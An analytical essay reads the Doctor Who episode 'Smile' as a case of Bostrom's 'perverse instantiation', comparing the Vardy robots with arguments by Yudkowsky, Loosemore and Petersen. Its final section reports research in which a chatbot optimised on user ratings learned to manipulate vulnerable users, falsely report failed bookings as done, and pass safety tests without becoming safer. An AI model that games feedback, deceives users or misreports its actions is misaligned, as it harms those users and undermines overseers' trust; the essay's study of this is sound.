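# Doctor Who's "Smile" (2017) as a story of perverse instantiation

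## The episode and the idea of perverse instantiation

"Smile" is an episode of *Doctor Who*, the British science-fiction series about the Doctor, an alien who travels through time and space. BBC One first showed it on 22 April 2017, as the second episode of the tenth series. Its robots have the job of keeping the people of a distant colony happy, and they end up killing anyone who is sad. This resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a machine meets the terms of its goal in a way its makers never wanted. There is no evidence that the episode's writer, Frank Cottrell-Boyce, had Bostrom's book in mind, so the comparison is an interpretation, and how well it holds depends on details of the plot.

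### The story in the order of its events

The episode opens late in its own story and leaves the Doctor to work out the earlier events, which begin with the evacuation of Earth in the far future. A colony ship, the *Erehwon*, carries survivors in hibernation pods to a new planet, where two kinds of robot serve the colony. The Vardy are a swarm of millions of tiny flying robots that build and run the city and make up its walls. They deal with people through the Emojibots (a name nobody uses on screen), child-sized robots that don't speak and have an emoji for a face. Each person wears a mood badge, a disc that shows the wearer's emotion as an emoji. The emoji never appears on the side the wearer is looking at, so people can read everyone's mood except their own.

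A small crew wakes before the other passengers to get the colony ready. According to the scene-by-scene recap on the television guide TVmaze, the Doctor works out that they were the best of the colonists and were meant to shepherd the Vardy. Then an elderly woman among them dies of natural causes. Her companions mourn her, and the grief spreads through the colony "like a virus", according to the synopsis on the fan site ESO Network. The Vardy, who have never encountered grief, take it for an enemy of happiness and kill everyone who shows it. One of the dead is a woman called Goodthing, whose young son, Praiseworthy, is still asleep on the ship.

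The Doctor (Peter Capaldi) arrives with his new companion, Bill Potts (Pearl Mackie), who has asked to see the future. They find an empty city. An Emojibot hands them badges and another serves them food, and the Doctor at first thinks they have arrived before the colonists. In a greenhouse he discovers that the sprinklers are feeding the plants a calcium fertiliser made from ground human bones. He and Bill get back to the TARDIS by continuing to smile. Believing that a ship full of colonists is on its way, the Doctor goes back to destroy the city, finds an old spacecraft inside it and prepares to blow up the engine. Bill, exploring the same craft, meets Praiseworthy, who asks whether they have arrived yet. The colonists have been inside the city all along, and the explosion would have killed them.

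The pods begin to open. The Doctor expects a massacre once the sleepers learn what happened to the crew, because they will grieve too. Some of them take up weapons despite his advice. Praiseworthy has wandered off into the city to look for his mother. The armed colonists find him with the Emojibots and shoot one of the robots, and the swarm in the walls attacks in response. The Doctor stops the fight by resetting the Vardy to their state before they mistook grief for a disease, and he offers to negotiate between them and the colonists.

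### The writer and the roboticist

Cottrell-Boyce is a novelist and screenwriter who also wrote the opening ceremony of the London 2012 Olympics. He had written one earlier *Doctor Who* episode, "In the Forest of the Night" (2014). Lawrence Gough directed "Smile", and the City of Arts and Sciences in Valencia served as the colony. About 4.25 million people watched the original broadcast, and later viewing raised the figure to 5.98 million. The episode scored 83 on the Appreciation Index, which rates how much viewers enjoyed a programme out of 100.

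The swarm is named after Andrew Vardy, a professor at Memorial University of Newfoundland, in Canada. He works on swarm robotics, the design of groups of simple robots that work together without a leader, as ants and bees do. *‘Who’ knew?*, an article by Kelly Foss that the university published just before the broadcast, describes how he scatters coloured pucks at random over a surface and his robots sort them into clusters. He hoped to extend the method to recyclable materials, and he was also working on robots that could form walls and enclosures. The fictional Vardy likewise make up the walls of their city and have no leader. When the colonists shoot the Emojibot, Bill warns them that they are not facing just one robot. The real research deals with pucks and walls, not human moods, so the order to keep people happy has some other source.

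Vardy and Cottrell-Boyce met through *Beta-Life*, an anthology for which 38 scientists and authors worked in pairs to imagine life in 2070 (Comma Press, 2015). Deighton's (2016) review traces the pairings to the 2013 European Conference on Artificial Life and explains that each of the nineteen stories has an afterword by a scientist. Cottrell-Boyce's story, "Bruno Wins!", drew on Vardy's ideas and took its title from Vardy's dog. In Deighton's summary, a man raises hopes for a new robot cleaning system that it cannot fulfil, and his dog then gets hair in the machinery. The story is comic and domestic, but the trouble somewhat resembles that in "Smile", where a death from old age, an equally ordinary part of life, upsets machines that were supposed to cope with people as they are. The two men stayed in touch, and Vardy told Foss of the name given to the robots in "Smile", "I guess he wanted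 to give me some credit."

Cottrell-Boyce has talked more about the shape of the episode than about where he got the idea for robots with orders to make people happy. In *The Crooked Smile*, a Doctor Who Magazine interview from just before the broadcast, he said his brief was to write Bill's first big adventure in space. He wanted a piece for two actors with long quiet stretches, like the 1960s episodes. The magazine introduced the interview as a conversation about Utopian settings and dystopian fiction that had come true.

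The script does refer openly to one older book through the ship's name, *Erehwon*, a respelling of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel about an apparently ideal country. Part of the novel argues that machines might evolve until they become conscious. Unaffiliated Critic's *Doctor Who 10×02* (2017), a long review, treats this fear as one of the central ideas of "Smile". The ship's name supports that reading well, as do the signs of a will of their own that the Vardy show towards the end. But the plot is even closer to another part of the novel, in which the Erewhonians punish misfortune as a crime and the narrator watches a court try a man for having lost his wife. Butler feared that machines would outgrow their makers, whereas Bostrom's machine can be dangerous precisely because it keeps doing the job it was built for.

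### Final goals, proxies and "Make us smile"

The Doctor explains what happened to the colonists with a fable about a magic haddock that grants wishes in ways the wisher did not intend. He tells them, "Magic haddock, like robots, don't think like people" (quoted in Unaffiliated Critic). Describing precisely how this applies to robots requires three terms.

A final goal is what a machine pursues for its own sake. A chess program's final goal is to win, and it captures a queen as a means to that end. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what people actually want. Smiles are a proxy for happiness because the two usually go together and a camera can count smiles. Perverse instantiation happens when a machine satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. A machine that breaks down or fails to reach its goal is not an example,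 however much damage it does, because it has not satisfied those criteria.

Bostrom's first illustration is the goal "Make us smile", which the legal scholar John Danaher discussed in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The programmers picture a machine that tells good jokes. A superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, might instead paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile, because this is faster and more reliable than telling jokes. If the programmers foresee this and forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it can produce the same permanent smiles by stimulating the part of the brain that controls them.

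Bostrom's next example suggests that the programmers could not have fixed the problem just by naming happiness as the goal instead of its outward sign. Given the goal "Make us happy", the machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them switched on. This is a harder case than the frozen faces. A paralysed person may be smiling but wretched, whereas the people with electrodes may really feel pleasure. They lack everything else they would have wanted along with it, such as friends, work and some reason to be pleased, which nobody wrote into the goal because nobody thought it needed saying.

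In a passage quoted in Danaher's IEET commentary, Bostrom writes, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal is to make people happy, and doing what the programmers had in mind is a separate goal that they never gave it. It would use its knowledge of their intentions only to serve its final goal, for instance by playing along until they could no longer switch it off. Danaher mentions an objection from Richard Loosemore, who argued that this picture assumes one particular style of AI system, which engineers need not build. Danaher himself saw a considerable problem with the idea of a machine playing along, since it makes it hard to treat good behaviour as evidence of anything.

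### Where the smile came from

The smile example appeared in the literature before Bostrom used it. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training intelligent machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and giving them the goal of increasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that such a machine might fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces.

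Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, later explained why he expected something so odd. The machine maximises a score that counts smiling faces without fixing their size. If it has an amount of matter *M* and each face takes an amount *m*, it can make *M*/*m* faces, which increases as *m* gets smaller. The best solution therefore uses the smallest thing that still counts as a face. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that when a machine maximises one quantity, unconstrained quantities tend to go to extremes as well.

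This claim is stronger than saying that instructions are ambiguous. A machine given a vague order might happen to settle on a harmless reading. On Yudkowsky's account that is unlikely, because the search for the highest score leads away from the ordinary cases people had in mind. This also explains why the ban on touching facial muscles did so little good in Bostrom's example. When a ban rules out the most extreme solution, the highest-scoring one left is likely to be extreme too.

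Hibbard rejected the criticism, answering that a superintelligence would have better recognition than any human and would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. Their disagreement is partly about engineering. Hibbard thought a good enough measure of happiness would still work when a powerful machine optimised for it, while Yudkowsky thought the machine would exploit any remaining flaw. I think most readers would agree that the electrode example supports Yudkowsky, because in it the machine makes no mistake about who is happy.

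### Older stories

Stories of this kind are very old. *Superintelligence 12*, an entry in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, mentions genies and King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Its earliest example with machines is "With Folded Hands" (1947), by the American writer Jack Williamson, in which robots built to serve people and guard them from harm do so thoroughly that they leave people nothing to do. When their inventor tries to stop them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented. The main character, who has seen this, quickly assures the robots that he is perfectly happy. In "Smile", made seventy years later, the crew also pretend to be happy, because their robots kill people who are not.

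TV Tropes' *Twelfth Doctor Era*, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, compares "Smile" with "The Happiness Patrol", a 1988 *Doctor Who* story in which Helen A, the ruler of a human colony, outlaws sadness and sends armed squads to kill people who show it. Unhappy colonists face much the same danger in both stories, but Helen A intends the killings. Her squads understand her orders and carry them out as she wishes, so more careful wording would not have saved anyone.

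## How an order to keep people happy leads to killing

The colonists in "Smile" meant well when they told the Vardy to keep people happy, but the instruction leads to killings that nobody ordered. The Vardy judge happiness by the mood badges. When a death brings grief, which nobody has prepared them for, they class it as the enemy of happiness. They then kill the people who are grieving, which gives the others more to grieve about.

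### The order

Reviewers and fan guides word the order slightly differently. In TVmaze's recap, the Vardy's job was to maintain happiness. In Tardis Wiki's *Sadness*, they had to keep the colonists happy "at all times", and TV Tropes' *Smile* adds that they had to see to the colonists' needs. "Maintain" makes any drop in happiness a fault to correct. "At all times" is stricter, since it rules out even temporary unhappiness. A human servant would assume the obvious exceptions. None of the versions covers unhappiness that the robots can't cure, and none includes an instruction to keep the colonists alive, presumably because it hardly seemed necessary.

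These gaps are usually harmless. The Vardy put up buildings and spread fertiliser on the wheat, and the Emojibots bring meals. In an early hint of trouble, which the episode plays as a joke, an Emojibot serves the Doctor two portions of food. He works out that the robots have detected his two hearts and taken him for two people, a mistake they would not make with humans, who have one heart each.

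### What the badge measures

The robots rely on the mood badge to measure happiness. Once a person puts it on, it moves round to their back, where everyone else can read it. According to Flickering Myth, a film and television site, the badge is also people's only way of communicating with the Emojibots. It can show that a woman is sad, but not that her mother has just died, that anyone would be sad in her place, or that she will probably feel better in a few months. The Emojibots can't ask her about any of this because they don't speak.

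The badge allows for degrees of unhappiness. When the Doctor first handles his, it shows a frown. An Emojibot briefly copies his frown, and nothing worse happens. Kilburn (2017), in *Doctor Who Series 10*, points out that Bill is too excited to look at the Doctor's badge, which would have shown her that he is considerably less happy than she is. The robots evidently tolerate some gloom. They turn dangerous in the greenhouse, after the Doctor has found the skeletons, when an Emojibot comes in with a sad face that changes to a skull. The trigger is therefore stronger than ordinary displeasure, but it is also broader than mourning, because the Doctor and Bill are horrified and frightened but have not lost anyone.

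### Smiling to stay alive

The Doctor explains that the robots mean well but have "got the wrong end of the stick", as quoted in Frame Rated's review. His remedy is to give them what they want, so he tells Bill to smile. Her badge changes to a smiley, and the Emojibots' faces change with it. On the way back to the TARDIS her smile slips, and a skull-faced robot immediately grabs her. Later, alone in the city, the Doctor meets another Emojibot and insists that he is happy until it walks past him.

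A forced smile might work for either of two reasons. A reviewer on Goodreads assumes that the robots use facial recognition and that a good enough smile fools it. The badge would then measure expressions, and a terrified person with the right expression would pass as happy. TV Tropes offers a kinder explanation, in which forcing a smile physically lifts a person's mood and the badge measures that real mood, though people are so bad at it that the effect soon wears off.

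The first explanation fits the chase better. Bill has just seen human bones in a grinder, and it is hard to believe that her mood recovers the moment she smiles and collapses the moment she stops. Even if the badge does detect real feeling, it detects only the feeling of that moment, which people can change without becoming happy in any sense the colonists cared about. According to the episode guide *10.2. Smile*, the body of the elderly woman who died first still has an active badge. Apparently the badge doesn't switch off when its wearer dies, which raises further doubts about the device.

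Faking happiness is difficult partly because people can't see their own badges. The Doctor and Bill have to judge how happy they seem from the badges on each other's backs and from the faces of the Emojibots, which act as a kind of mirror. Frame Rated describes a "mood feedback loop", in which people unconsciously copy the expressions of the emojis they see. If so, a cheerful robot might help someone keep smiling, while a skull would presumably make it harder when they most need to smile.

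The crew had learned the same trick before they died. In the first scene set in the colony, Kezzia keeps a fixed smile as she tells her sister Goodthing that their mother is dead. She begs Goodthing to smile too, but Goodthing can't, and her badge turns to a frown. An Emojibot hugs her while the swarm comes down from the ceiling, and Kezzia pleads with the robots to give her sister a moment. Both women are grieving, and the only difference the robots can detect is that Kezzia hides it better.

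### How the Vardy classified grief

The robots had seen frowns before the first death, and the badge had an emoji for them. But they did not understand that grief is a normal response to losing someone, that it usually eases with time, or that a grieving person may not want anyone to take it away. Accounts of the episode disagree about what the robots mistook it for. Fanbase Press, a popular culture site, says they treated sadness as a virus and killed the host to stop it spreading. TV Tropes likewise says they believe they are containing a plague. ESO Network's synopsis describes grief as an enemy and uses the virus only as a comparison.

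Reel World Theology's *Who·ology* quotes the Doctor as saying that the Vardy identified grief "as the enemy of happiness, and anyone experiencing grief as a problem". Frame Rated also puts the words "grief as plague" in quotation marks, so the comparison with disease probably comes from the script as well. The safest reading takes the Doctor's explanation as the robots' reasoning and "plague" as a description of how grief seemed to spread.

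The two descriptions lead to the same deaths for different reasons. If grief is a plague, killing a mourner is meant to protect everybody else, as a farmer might slaughter an infected animal to save the herd. If grief is simply an enemy, the mourner's death is a success in itself, even if nobody else was at risk. Either way, the reason to kill comes from the second half of the Doctor's sentence, where the problem shifts from the grief to the person. Tardis Wiki explains that for the Vardy, "eliminating sadness meant eliminating sad people", whereas people who call grief a problem usually want to comfort the mourner.

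### The grief tsunami

The killing takes seconds. The Vardy surround a person at high speed and strip the body to the bone, according to another Tardis Wiki entry. Goodthing dies this way in front of her sister, who bursts into tears, and the robots close in on her as well.

The Doctor works out the larger pattern from a digital book that Bill finds beside the elderly woman's body. He puts its pictures of the dead in order of time of death. The woman died of natural causes, a few people died after her, and then many died very quickly. This is the "grief tsunami", or "tsunami of grief", as Unaffiliated Critic quotes it. Kilburn presumes that the woman was Praiseworthy's grandmother, which would make her the mother of Goodthing and Kezzia. If so, the news that leads to Goodthing's death is news of the first death. By the time she hears it, dozens of people are already dead, according to Kezzia.

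A small example with invented numbers shows how one natural death can empty a colony. Suppose there are 15 crew members and one dies naturally. Each death leaves two new mourners, as long as enough people remain. A mourner scores 0 for happiness and everyone else scores 1. At each stage, the Vardy kill everyone who is mourning.

| Stage | Living | Mourners | Average happiness | Total happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
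| After the natural death | 14 | 2 | 0.86 | 12 |
| After the Vardy kill 2 mourners | 12 | 4 | 0.67 | 8 |
| After they kill 4 more | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| After they kill the last 8 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The deaths come in groups of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which resembles the sequence the Doctor finds in the book. The average in the last row is undefined because it would mean dividing zero by zero.

The growth in killings depends on how many mourners each death leaves. If each leaves two, the number doubles every round. If each left fewer than one new mourner on average, the killing would tend to die out. Epidemiologists reason about infections in the same way, by asking how many new cases each case causes, so the Vardy would have some reason to see a plague. But they are mistaken about what spreads it. If they had left the first two mourners alone, there would have been no further deaths and nobody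 new to mourn. After the first round, the Vardy's own killings spread the grief, and each new group of mourners looks like further evidence of an outbreak.

Forced smiles would stop the killing without making anyone happier. Suppose the eight grieving survivors in the third row all smile convincingly. Their badges now average 1, the highest possible score, so the robots have no reason to kill anyone else, even though their actual happiness still averages 0.

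### Three readings of the order

How well the Vardy have done by the end of the example depends on what "keep people happy" means. It could mean raising the colonists' average happiness, raising their total happiness (which also grows with the number of happy people), or making sure that no colonist is unhappy.

The first killings lower the crew's average happiness. Before them, 12 of the 14 living crew are happy, an average of 0.86. Killing the two mourners leaves 12 people, but four of them are now in mourning, so the average falls to 0.67. It would have risen to 1 if the survivors' moods had not changed. A machine trying to raise the average would therefore kill the mourners only if it ignored how a death affects the survivors.

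The robots have even less excuse if happiness is measured by the total. It stands at 12 before the first killings and would stay at 12 afterwards even if nobody mourned the victims, because they each score 0. If a mourner counted as −1 instead, the total would start at 10 and the killings would seem to raise it to 12, but new mourning would actually lower it to 4 and then to −8. The last round of killings would then raise the total to 0, because everyone still alive is miserable by that stage. Even that is worse than if the Vardy had waited for the first two mourners to recover, which would have left 14 happy people, with a total of 14 and an average of 1.

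If the rule is that no colonist may be unhappy, the number of unhappy colonists goes from 2 to 4 to 8 and then to 0. An empty colony satisfies this rule because nobody is left to be unhappy, but its average happiness is undefined and its total happiness is well below what was possible. The rule can also explain the killings even if the robots understood grief. A machine that predicted every round of mourning could still carry on, because the count would eventually reach zero. Waiting for the mourners to recover would also have satisfied the rule, but more slowly, and the order was to keep people happy at all times.

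This last reading therefore fits the massacre best. It also fits TVmaze's summary, in which the Vardy "expanded the definition of happiness", if that means happiness came to include the absence of grief. It fits the robots' other behaviour less well. If they wanted only to avoid having unhappy colonists, they should be content with an empty city, but they welcome the Doctor and Bill with badges and a meal. An Emojibot also offers Praiseworthy a badge, and looks unhappy when he asks where his mother is. Kilburn describes the robots as "unhappy without people but unhappiest when people were incomprehensibly sad". They seem to have a second duty to look after whoever is there, and TV Tropes' mention of the colonists' needs would account for that duty.

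### The A.V. Club's objection

Even this much logic is hard to extract from the episode. Alasdair Wilkins complained in his review for *The A.V. Club* that the script never makes the robots' reasoning clear, and he did not find "they think differently" a compelling explanation for an entity that can't speak for itself. Slant Magazine's *Doctor Who Recap* also found the plot's logic strained in places. The m0vie blog's *Doctor Who* (2017) had less trouble with this part of the story and treated the killings as a simple misinterpretation of the command to keep humans happy. But that command can be interpreted in at least three ways, which call for different actions.

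Wilkins has a point about the Doctor's fable of the magic haddock, which explains much of how the order leads to killing. In the speech, which TV Fanatic's *Doctor Who Quotes* gives at length, a fisherman wishes for his son to come home from the war and for a hundred pieces of gold. The son comes home in a coffin, and the king sends the gold in recognition of his heroic death. The fisherman uses his last wish to undo the first two. The haddock has clearly kept to the words of the wish, because a dead son has still, in a sense, come home. The Doctor never gives a matching explanation for the robots of how a dead colonist counts as a happy one. Viewers have to work out for themselves that killing unhappy colonists would satisfy the rule against unhappy colonists.

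After watching the episode twice, Wilkins guessed that the Vardy might think of humanity as a single entity, so that killing a grieving person is like deleting a corrupted file. They don't understand, on his reading, that the killing spreads the sadness. In the example, this amounts to judging the crew by its average. Killing the two grieving people in a crew of 14 appears to raise the score from 0.86 to 1, but only if the Vardy don't realize that the deaths will make others grieve. Wilkins's guess explains the first killings well.

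The guess explains the later ones less well. After the first round, the score has fallen to 0.67 and the number of corrupted files has doubled. A machine looking after a single entity ought to notice it getting worse. By the third row every file is corrupt, and deleting them all would destroy what the machine was trying to repair. The guess works only if the Vardy never check their results, or if they blame each new failure on the supposed disease.

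Adam Writes Everything's blog review *A New Intelligence Doctor Who Smile* (2017) has a fuller version that avoids part of this problem. In it, the single entity is the whole city, a mind spread across trillions of tiny machines. The city regards the colonists as squishier robots and as parts of its own body, so an unhappy human is a faulty part. The city tries to repair it first, but something with trillions of parts moves easily from repairing one to taking it apart and reusing the material. This explains the fertiliser, which the corrupted file does not.

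It also changes the arithmetic, because the machines now count towards the average. If the example includes a million of them, another invented number, and each scores 1 for working properly, the average after the last human dies is exactly 1 instead of undefined. A city that counted itself in this way could therefore kill everyone and record a slightly higher average than when the first two people began to mourn.

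However, the Doctor's explanation doesn't mention this. He says the Vardy saw anyone who was grieving as a problem, which suggests that they judged people one at a time. That is all they would need to do to enforce a rule that no colonist may be unhappy.

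## Whether the robots' error fits Bostrom's idea

To fit Bostrom's definition, the Vardy must satisfy the criteria of their final goal in a way that violates the colonists' intentions. They plainly violate those intentions, but whether they satisfy the criteria depends on what the order to keep people happy required. If it called for high average or total happiness, they fail. If it meant that no colonist may be unhappy, they have succeeded by the time the Doctor lands, because everybody who could be unhappy is dead or asleep.

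This success can't last, because the sleepers will grieve when they wake and learn what happened. A machine that aimed to keep the number of unhappy colonists at zero permanently would have killed them in their pods. The Vardy, whose city surrounds the ship, leave the sleepers alone, and when Praiseworthy wanders out, an Emojibot offers him a badge. The Vardy apparently react to grief when they meet it and don't plan ahead to prevent it, whereas the machines in Bostrom's examples are far more thorough.

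Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation doesn't require the machine to misunderstand anything, and he thinks the machine may know exactly what its makers meant. The Vardy don't know what their makers meant, which is the main reason to doubt that the term applies to them.

### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

The notes in *Superintelligence 12* use a satnav as a comparison. If a driver enters the wrong address, the satnav gives good directions to the wrong place, but if someone connects its wires wrongly, it probably won't work at all. The Vardy seem to be wired correctly, because they maintain the city and feed the wheat. But a satnav can also have the right address and an out-of-date map, and send the driver into a river. Whether "perverse instantiation" is the right label depends on whether the Vardy have the wrong goal, like the wrong address, or a mistaken understanding of the world,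 like the out-of-date map.

The order itself is the evidence that the robots were given the wrong goal, since it covered happiness but left out survival. Danaher's commentary for the IEET attributes such omissions to biases that keep programmers from considering some ways of reaching a goal, and therefore from forbidding them. Hardly anyone would consider killing the mourners as a way to reduce grief. On this view, the robots followed a flawed order as it was given.

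The Doctor's account of how the robots saw grief is evidence that they misunderstood the world. They took grief, a normal response to loss, for an enemy of happiness, and they did not foresee that each killing would cause more grief. Physicians once bled their patients, and some of the patients died. Nobody would call this perverse instantiation, because the physicians sincerely wanted to cure their patients but had a false theory of illness.

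Correcting one fault at a time gives a rough idea of how much each contributes to the killing.

| | Robots think grief is a plague | Robots know that grief passes |
|---|---|---|
| Order covers happiness only | They kill the mourners, as in the episode | They wait, unless the order forbids even brief unhappiness |
| Order also protects life | They isolate or sedate the mourners | They comfort the mourners or leave them alone |

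If the robots' order had also required them to protect life, it would have prevented the killings whatever they believed, although they might have quarantined the mourners for weeks. Correcting their belief would have prevented the killings only if the order allowed some temporary unhappiness. The order's failure to protect life therefore matters more than the mistaken belief, which supports calling the story a case of perverse instantiation.

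Even so, Bostrom's own examples are purer cases of perverse instantiation. The machine that implants electrodes has no false beliefs, and better information would not stop it. Unaffiliated Critic describes the Vardy as machines that "have misunderstood their programming", but Bostrom's machine correctly understands its programming, which is itself flawed.

### The magic haddock

The Doctor's fable fits Bostrom's idea better than the robots do. In TV Fanatic's version of the speech, the fisherman wishes for his son's return and for gold, and the son's death in the war grants both wishes. Nothing suggests that the haddock made a mistake. The fisherman left out only what seemed too obvious to mention. Doctor Who TV's *12 Notable Moments From Smile* praises the tale for summing up the episode perfectly, but the haddock has no equivalent of the robots' false belief about grief.

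The haddock's motives are also unclear. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* distinguishes the genies of fiction, who trick people on purpose to teach them about rash wishes, from machines that pursue a goal exactly and violate unstated goals as a side effect. A fish that grants wishes in return for its life could belong to either group. The Doctor is sure that the Vardy mean well, so they belong with the machines.

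The speech has another moral. According to TVmaze, the Doctor gives it to the colonists after the reset, and he tells them their city proves that "granting all your wishes is not a good idea". This would be true even if the haddock had brought the son home alive. ESO Network's *Timestamp 274 Smile* traces the fable to two older stories. In "The Tale of the Fisherman and the Fish", best known in Pushkin's version, the fish grants a greedy wife's wishes just as she means them, until she asks for too much and loses everything. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Bostrom's term covers only this second kind of wish. Unaffiliated Critic takes a lesson closer to Pushkin's from the episode, that trying to achieve universal happiness is never a good idea.

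### What counts as an intention

Even the condition that the Vardy seem to meet easily, violating their makers' intentions, is open to dispute. Wolf-Brenner argued in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* (2021) that "intention" is too vague a word to separate perverse instantiation from ordinary problem-solving.

Wolf-Brenner thinks that when a goal is vague, the fault lies with the people who set it. "Make us smile" doesn't specify what counts as a smile, or whether the machine should aim for the number of smiles, their length or their intensity. Nor does it specify who "us" includes, so a machine might produce "a lot of smiling corpses". He compares this to asking for a sandwich and getting ham and cheese from someone who had no way of knowing you're a vegetarian. They haven't violated your intentions, because you told them only half of what you wanted.

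The colonists' order has similar gaps, and by this reasoning the robots are not to blame for filling them badly. But the comparison fails once somebody objects. A friend who learned you were vegetarian would take the sandwich away, whereas the robots carry on when Kezzia begs them to give her sister a moment. Perhaps they can't understand her, since Flickering Myth describes the badge as people's only way of communicating with the Emojibots. In TVmaze's recap, however, Goodthing tells a robot in the fields to wrap things up, which suggests that they can follow speech.

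Wolf-Brenner also thinks the definition fails when the goal is clear. His example is AlphaGo, a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in four games out of five. In the second game it played Move 37, which surprised even its designers. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. The designers wanted the program to win, but they can't have intended a move that had never occurred to them. If every unintended way of reaching a goal is a perverse instantiation, Move 37 is one too. Such surprises are hard to avoid, because even a simple learning program has more options than anyone can check. With three possible actions at each step, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of ten steps.

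He suggests that people may be confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated", and the definition works in most cases once the two are separated. A method is unintended if the makers would have rejected it had someone described it to them beforehand. AlphaGo's designers would have been delighted with a strong legal move, even an unanticipated one. The colonists would never have agreed to killing mourners, so the Vardy's method violates their intentions even though they never thought to rule it out. This test works less well for milder methods. If the robots had given mourners a drug to dull their grief for a few weeks, some colonists might have welcomed it and others refused.

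### What an intelligent machine would know

A human servant given the same order would have known, without being told, that it did not allow killing. It seems natural to expect at least as much of a machine far cleverer than any human. Loosemore bases an argument on this expectation in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He argues mainly against a scenario from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore calls this machine the Maverick Nanny.

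Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. When it announces the dopamine plan and everyone protests, it has strong evidence that this has happened. It can go ahead only if it treats its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. It would then be acting as if it were infallible while knowing that it is not. A machine with such a contradiction at its core would presumably have made similar blunders throughout its development and never become superintelligent.

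Loosemore also proposes a safeguard, "checking code" that makes the machine consult its programmers whenever its plans seem to depart from what they say they want. Yudkowsky had objected to a similar idea, arguing that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore replies that the machine would consult them before the rewiring unless its designers had put efficiency above everything else, which they need not do. He prefers a design called "swarm relaxation", in which many weak constraints jointly determine what the machine does, so that no single badly worded goal can take over. The Vardy are physically a swarm, but their treatment of people seems to depend on one order and one badge, which is the kind of brittle arrangement he warns against.

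Bostrom replies that a machine can know what people meant without having it as a goal. A commenter on Loosemore's essay gives the example of programmers who define benevolence in code as B001 when they really want B002. The machine may work out that they would prefer B002, but it has no reason to switch, because its goal is to maximise B001. Loosemore answered that such comments merely repeat the position his essay attacks.

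The disagreement is about whether a badly written goal counts as an error by the machine's own standards. Loosemore treats the dopamine plan as faulty reasoning, which a machine aware of its own fallibility ought to correct. But the plan may follow correctly from a goal that the programmers got wrong. Knowing that it is fallible gives the machine a reason to double-check that the drip maximises pleasure, which it may, but not by itself a reason to pursue a different goal. Loosemore's case for checking code is stronger, because it depends only on what designers choose to build.

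Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, questions whether a machine could start out with a finished goal. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that can never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper to make them. Petersen points out that the machine becomes much less threatening if a paperclip must have some chance of being useful. Nobody could write all these details in advance, so the machine would have to learn its final goal, and Bostrom agrees with him about that.

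Learning a final goal is puzzling, because the machine needs some standard for telling a better goal from a worse one, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the machine's goals and beliefs fit together. People seem to reason like this when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value company over money. Petersen thinks such reasoning would let ethics begin to influence the machine's goals. He admits that coherence alone may not be enough, since a perfectly coherent Caligula could still set out to maximise suffering. So he adds beliefs that he thinks any superintelligence would hold, starting from the need to cooperate with its future selves to carry out a plan.

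The Vardy do something like the learning Petersen describes, but they do it badly. They begin with a vague goal, encounter grief, which the goal doesn't cover, and decide how it relates to happiness. Petersen suggests that several reward signals might be harder to cheat than one. His example of the danger is a paperclip machine that learns to stare at photographs of paperclips because its reward comes from a camera. The Vardy have only the badge to go on. If they had also tried to keep up the number of living colonists, every killing would have counted against them.

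The Vardy are still not useful evidence in the dispute between Loosemore and Bostrom, which is about a machine that knows what people meant. Loosemore could say that cleverer robots would have stopped, and Bostrom could say that these robots never understood what people meant. Unaffiliated Critic would have preferred an ending in which the newly self-aware Vardy came to understand death and grief. That would have been a real test, because if they had then stopped killing, ignorance would have been the cause, whereas carrying on would have made them much more like Bostrom's machine.

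### Evidence from AI systems

Experiments on real AI systems come closer to such a test. Many concern reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines the thumbs-up that users give a chatbot, a measure a little like the mood badge. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its makers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

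The study used 128,000 opening prompts in 28 variations on four situations: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When its booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through, because users marked it down for admitting the error.

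The most revealing result came from the therapy conversations, where the researchers used background information to portray some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable in this way, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could clearly still give good advice, whereas the Vardy show no sign of knowing a better way to treat a mourner.

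It is harder to say whether the chatbot understood that it was doing wrong. When Williams and colleagues let it reason in a private scratchpad, they found some signs of deliberate manipulation, but more often they found distorted justifications for whatever the training had rewarded, which they call motivated reasoning. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These experiments used simulated users, but OpenAI later withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered real users.

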